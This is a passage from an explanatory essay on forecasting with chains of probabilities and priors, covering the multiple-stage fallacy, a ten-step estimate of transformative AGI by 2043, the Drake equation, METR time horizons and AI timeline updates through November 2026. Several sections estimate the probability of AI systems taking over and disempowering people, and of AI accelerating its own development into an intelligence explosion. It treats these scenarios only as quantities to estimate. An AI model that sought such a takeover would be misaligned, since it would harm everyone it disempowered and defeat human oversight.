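For takeover, he considered the speed of AI progress and general incompetence in government as possible shared causes. He also considered raising his probability for the fifth step, because a world in which AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage may usually be one in which they can go on to disempower everyone. But he saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone's *beliefs* about the two might still be correlated, for instance if both rest on trust in the same expert.

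Yudkowsky singled out a calculation by Jeff Kaufman as an extreme case of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics to work, meaning that people are frozen after death and later revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes without finding a likely one. He also had no motive to get a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

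He did admit one mistake in his first attempt. He had included so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of causing failure. He could find and correct this because he had written the categories down. If he had announced only a low overall probability, neither he nor his critics could have seen what was wrong with it.

Kaufman also notes that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive steps to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the final share. But a business can measure how many of the people who reached one page went on to the next, so its conditional probabilities come from data, which nobody has for takeover. The example shows that the multiplication is sound, but it doesn't show that people can estimate the probabilities without data.

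### Ten steps to 2043

A chain from 2023 shows how much can depend on these inputs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They stressed that AI could make huge progress, or even exceed human abilities at great expense, without meeting this high bar.

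| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the process | 70% |
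| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Raising the lowest factor from 16% to 50% would bring it to 1.25%, and treating that step as certain would bring it only to 2.5%. Unlike in the Drake equation, no single factor is responsible for the low result. The ten factors have a geometric mean of 58%, and multiplying ten numbers of that size is enough to produce 0.4% (own calculation).

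The probabilities for running costs, robots and chips need the most scrutiny. An AI that could learn almost any job faster than a person might also help with all three. If each of these steps had an 80% chance once the first two had succeeded, the total would be 4.6%, more than eleven times the published figure (own calculation). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make their probabilities conditional, and the short deadline gave them a reason to keep the numbers low. If the algorithms arrived in 2040, for example, only three years would be left to build the factories.

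Anyone who updates the estimate as 2043 approaches will face Silver's problem. Suppose the first two steps succeed. Setting them to 100% and changing nothing else raises the total to 1.7%. If their success also justifies raising each of the next three steps to 80%, the total becomes 19% (own calculation). The second total is eleven times the first because it treats the early successes as evidence about the later steps.

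### The chance that the chain is wrong

An estimator can get every number right for a chain that has the wrong structure. Let $c$ be the probability that the chain gives, $\epsilon$ the chance that the chain is seriously wrong, and $r$ the risk if it is. The overall probability is

$$P = (1-\epsilon)\,c + \epsilon\, r$$

This can't be lower than $\epsilon r$, no matter how small $c$ is. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about particle colliders, after physicists had published extremely low estimates of the chance of a collider causing a disaster. Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and the possible flaw contributes about a thousand times as much to it as the calculated risk does (own calculation).

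If there is a 10% chance that the ten steps behind the 0.4% estimate misdescribe how AI will develop, and a 20% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if they do, the total probability is 2.4%. Less than a sixth of that comes from the chain of steps. The rest is a 2% floor (10% × 20%), and adding steps cannot lower the total below it. Going from six steps at 50% to twelve lowers $c$ from 1.6% to 0.02%, but with the same floor the total falls only from 3.4% to 2.0% (own calculation).

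The same formula limits high probabilities. Someone who uses the widest prior on the origin of life is 99.99% sure that we are alone in the observable universe. If they allow a 10% chance that this prior is unsuitable, and would in that case accept the 39% from the prior of Sandberg and colleagues, their confidence falls to 94% (own calculation).

The weak point of the argument is $r$, which someone has to choose without a chain of steps to help. It isn't always large. If Carlsmith's prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark rests on a faulty calculation, the events are still extremely improbable, so the floor is close to zero. The floor matters for takeover because informed people give takeover a substantial probability on other grounds.

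Correcting a chain's structure can also lower the estimate. In a second essay, the economist pointed out that Carlsmith's steps describe a single path to catastrophe and leave out when anything happens. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and if researchers solve it completely before an uncontrolled system takes over, there is no catastrophe. The economist therefore turned the chain into a race between a takeover, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters, and drew the dates from the survey answers. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

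The probabilities of the steps stayed fixed at their means, so the change came from the timing. The survey's median date for a solution was 2060, and for a catastrophe it was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked. A model that used only these medians would always have the solution arrive too late, but with a range of dates it sometimes arrives before the catastrophe.

How often the solution comes first also depends on correlation. Suppose the two dates follow bell curves, centred on 2060 for the solution and 2055 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first 41% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because faster AI progress brings both forward, it comes first only 23% of the time (own calculation). The essay also counts only a solution that removes the risk completely and arrives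 all at once, which the economist acknowledged was unrealistic.

### When life elsewhere is good news

In the Drake equation, correlation between the factors can reverse what a piece of evidence implies. Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that finding life on another planet would be bad news for humanity, because it would suggest that life starts easily and so make it more likely that the Great Filter lies ahead of us.

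*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) tests this with three unknown probabilities. In the paper, $r$ is the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life, $s$ is the chance that such life leads to a civilization like ours, and $q$ is the chance that the civilization becomes visible across the observable universe. If there are $N$ suitable planets, the probability that none produces a visible civilization is $(1-rsq)^N$. Finding primitive life on one given planet then multiplies the weight of each combination of $r$, $s$ and $q$ by $r$.

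They first gave all three probabilities independent uniform priors, and then independent log-uniform priors from $10^{-100}$ to 1. With both priors, finding life lowered the expected value of $q$, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued. Finding a civilization like ours lowered it much further. But when they set $r$, $s$ and $q$ equal, with one log-uniform prior on their shared value, finding life *raised* the expected value of $q$.

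They consider this third prior because some possible universes may be generally good at producing complexity, while others are generally sterile. If so, evidence that one stage is easy is also evidence that the others are. They consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a good choice, but they show that the reversal still occurs if a small part of the prior's weight goes to all the other combinations.

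The table gives the expected value of $q$ for $10^{22}$ planets, which is roughly the number they suggest. The values are our own calculations.

| Evidence | Independent log-uniform priors | Perfectly correlated log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| An empty sky | 0.42% | 1 in 5 billion |
| An empty sky and primitive life on one planet | 0.35% | 1 in 40 million |

With the correlated prior, the empty sky lowers our estimated chance of survival by a factor of about 20 million, and finding life then raises it by a factor of more than 100. The initial drop is so large because the three equal probabilities have to multiply to less than about $10^{-22}$, so each has to be below roughly $10^{-7}$. With independent priors, a small $r$ or $s$ is enough to explain the silence, and $q$ hardly changes. Sandberg and colleagues' reassurance that an empty sky is only weak evidence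 about our survival therefore depends on treating the chance of survival as unrelated to the chance that life begins.

Someone who gave the two priors equal weight would also have to welcome the discovery of life, because it would raise the expected value of $q$ from 0.22% to 0.35% (own calculation). Under the correlated prior, an empty sky implies that life is so rare that finding it on a given planet would practically rule that prior out.

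## Whether AI timelines hang on one prior

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for 2043 multiplies ten probabilities, but most models of when advanced AI will arrive assume exponential growth in some measure of what AI systems can do and calculate when it will reach the level a milestone requires. Forecasters can measure the present level and the growth rate, at least roughly, but they mostly have to guess the required level, so it needs a prior.

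If $X_0$ is the present level, $d$ the doubling time and $R$ the required level, the waiting time is

$$T = d \, \log_2 \frac{R}{X_0}$$

Each extra power of ten in the requirement $R$ adds the same amount to $T$, so a log-uniform prior on $R$ becomes a uniform prior on the date. A power of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months if the level doubles every 4 months and 23 months if it doubles every 7 (own calculation).

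A wide prior therefore affects the estimate much less here than in the Drake equation, where each power of ten in $f_l$ changes N tenfold. A wide enough prior could still decide the answer. With a 4-month doubling time, the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude that Sandberg and colleagues used for abiogenesis would become one of 55 years in the date (own calculation). But the priors in the debate about AI are far narrower.

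### From 16 hours to a work-year

The most common measure in these models is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

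In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose a milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours. Seven doublings take 28 months (to September 2028) at a 4-month doubling time and 49 months (to June 2030) at a 7-month doubling time. Tripling the requirement to three work-years adds only about 6 months at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one (own calculation).

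The doubling time matters more in this example. Changing it from 4 to 7 months delays the milestone as much as multiplying the requirement by 37 would (own calculation).

### What the 16 hours measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set had 228 tasks after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. The times for these tasks are also uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A 30% cut would delay the milestone by only 2 months at the faster rate, and a 60% cut by 5 (own calculation).

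The choice of tasks can matter much more, so a requirement in hours means little unless the forecaster says which tasks it applies to. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Starting from those horizons would add 21 to 27 months (own calculation). In the other direction, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. On those tasks, AI systems would already meet a requirement of one work-year.

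Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that they are. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports the simple formula in that range. The data can't show whether this continues up to 2,000 hours.

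Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI uses AI internally, he finds that the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they suggest that the doubling time could be longer for real work than for test tasks.

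On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. If the milestone requires this kind of judgment, a horizon measured on coding tasks is the wrong quantity to extrapolate.

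### Computing power and repeated trials

Older models had wider priors on the requirement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She measured the requirement in arithmetic operations and took several possible values for it from biology. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, it performs about $10^{24}$ over the billion seconds (roughly 30 years) a person takes to become a fully trained adult. At the other extreme, she put the total computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about $10^{41}$ operations.

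These two values are 17 powers of ten apart. If the affordable amount of computation grew tenfold every two years, it would reach them 34 years apart, and moving 10% of the prior's weight from one to the other would change the mean date by 3.4 years (own calculation). Cotra spread her weight over these and several intermediate values. Her median was about 2050, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

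Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy used no requirement at all. It asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is $1/m$, and $n$ years have failed, the chance in the next year is $1/(m+n)$. The chance of success within the next $k$ years is

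$$\frac{k}{m+n+k-1}$$

For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, with 64 failures behind us, the formula gives the following results (own calculation).

| Assumed chance in the first year | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

When the assumed chance of success is small, it decides the answer, because 64 failures are hardly surprising if that chance was one in a thousand. The same failures are strong evidence against a chance of one in two, so the results in the first two rows differ less than the assumptions behind them. Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by computing power. His central estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

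### Why Kokotajlo's forecast moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate coding and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group's later model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

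In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. But he also cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its measurements and new models continued the fast trend.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change might have contributed. Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour at the time. Reaching three work-years at the old doubling time would take 69 months, and reaching one work-year at the new one would take 44 months. The smaller requirement accounts for 25% to 35% of this reduction, depending on which change is applied first, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest (own calculation). His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast also suggests that the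 doubling time mattered more. Lifland shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions no cut to his requirement.

By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

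An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The table shows the results of changing one value at a time (own calculation).

| Assumption | Months until the requirement |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Requirement of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
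| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

Uncertainty about the *present* matters most here. A survey of Anthropic's employees found an average uplift of 4, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound. The formula subtracts 1 from each, leaving 3 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of 75 (own calculation).

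All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the parameters for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his own values.

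### The shape of the curve

The formula for $T$ assumes a constant doubling time. The original *AI 2027* forecast also gave weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for any number of doublings has a limit:

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 10\,d$$

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and gives the waiting time for each curve (own calculation).

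| Required horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 26 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 2,000 hours | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 20,000 hours | 72 months | 41 months | 26 months |
| 2 million hours | 119 months | 68 months | 33 months |
| $10^{100}$ hours | 191 years | 109 years | 40 months |

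With the accelerating curve, the prior on the requirement hardly matters. Even an implausibly high requirement puts the milestone less than two years later than a requirement of one work-year would.

This curve was a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a long post by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. The post argues that the model lacked good reasons for its assumptions, and that an update Lifland released that June fixed only some of the problems. In titotal's view, a model needs a strong conceptual justification, or a good fit with existing data, before anyone bases decisions on it.

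Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. He and his colleagues had published it partly so that others could see and criticise the reasoning behind their dates. That is a good reason to publish a model, but the best available model may still be too inaccurate to rely on.

METR's data give the accelerating curve little support. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity in a finite time. The trend has sped up since then, but that might be a temporary effect of one new technique. The tenfold-a-year analysis predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

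Some critics conclude that forecasters should focus less on parameter ranges and more on the model's assumptions, such as whether AI can speed up its own development, because these largely determine the answer. Lifland disagreed that his group's model assumes an intelligence explosion. Many of its simulations don't contain one, and its 90th percentile for superintelligence was later than 2100. Users can also enter parameters that make an explosion unlikely. The table still supports the critics' view that the choice of curve is important. For requirements of 2,000 hours or more, tripling the requirement changes the date less than switching between the last two columns does.

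Another critic objected that the inputs were too precise. If a forecaster can't say why 40 is a better median for a parameter than 50, the critic would keep both and report a range of forecasts. With a doubling time of 4 to 7 months and a requirement of one to three work-years, the forecast in the example above ranges from September 2028 to May 2031 (own calculation).

### The median and the chance before 2028

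The same change in a prior can affect a median date and the chance of arrival before a given year very differently. The next table starts from the 16-hour horizon of May 2026 and uses a 4-month doubling time. The horizon would double five times in the roughly 20 months before the start of 2028, so the milestone comes before 2028 only if it requires a horizon of less than 512 hours. We calculated all the values ourselves.

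| Prior on the required horizon | Median date | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2,000 hours | September 2028 | 0 |
| Log-normal, median 2,000 hours, standard deviation half an order of magnitude | September 2028 | 12% |
| Log-uniform, 200 to 20,000 hours | September 2028 | 20% |
| Log-normal, median 2,000 hours, standard deviation one order of magnitude | September 2028 | 28% |
| Uniform, 200 to 20,000 hours | June 2029 | 2% |
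| Log-uniform, 200 to 2 million hours | October 2029 | 10% |

The first four priors have the same median date, but the chance of arrival before 2028 ranges from 0 to 28%. Replacing the log-uniform prior with a uniform one over the same range moves the median by only nine months but cuts that chance by a factor of about 13. Someone planning for 2027 therefore needs to know how much probability the prior puts on small requirements, which the median doesn't show.

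The late tail is just as easy to miss. Suppose someone with the log-uniform prior from 200 to 20,000 hours adds a 10% chance that no time horizon is enough. The median date becomes only about six weeks later (own calculation), but the chance that the milestone never arrives by this route rises from zero to 10%. The mean date becomes infinite, which is one reason to report a median.

Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, made a similar adjustment. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that it arrives after 2034. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason late dates are so uncertain is that computing power and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so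 the same uncertainty about the requirement spans more years.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The low tail of one of these distributions became important on 5 November, when METR published a study of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

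In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table lists their results for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

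| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

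For the last row, they kept the model's priors and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speed-up. Under Kokotajlo's priors, this removed more than 96% of them. The few that remained had hardly affected the earlier median, but they now determine the whole forecast, so the result depends on the shape of the priors' tails. It also depends on which observations the simulations have to match. When the group also required AI to have sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

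An observation this unlikely may also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up if it was. After seeing the speed-up, they should raise the 10% to 45% (own calculation). Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, called for much more and better concrete evidence. Several of the methods in the table use Anthropic's own data about the same period, so they are not independent checks.

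In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, and warns that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But many of these errors had the same cause, an unexpectedly fast trend, so they count as little more than one observation. They are also weak evidence of how high the requirement is.

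### Whether automation leads to an explosion

Even with a reliable date for full automation, we wouldn't know how fast AI would improve afterwards. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, simulated a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that have taken over AI research keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of computers. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The uncertain inputs were the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and the returns to research, $r$.

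If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the quality of software $r$ times, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to that quality, then each doubling of quality takes

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 11% less time, and progress accelerates until it runs into a limit. With $r = 0.8$, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows down (own calculation).

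The chance that progress accelerates is therefore the share of the prior on $r$ that lies above 1. If the prior is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6, that chance is 58%. Dropping the lower limit to 0.1 reduces it to 36% (own calculation). The change is substantial but much smaller than those in the Drake equation, because these priors cover only one or two powers of ten.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that METR's study of Anthropic made him expect full automation much sooner but raised his estimate of an explosion only moderately. The speed of progress has already roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against the view that such a shortage would prevent any large gain. A shortage could still stop the acceleration later. Some improvements in software may also appear only when developers train larger models, which a fixed stock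 of computers would not allow.
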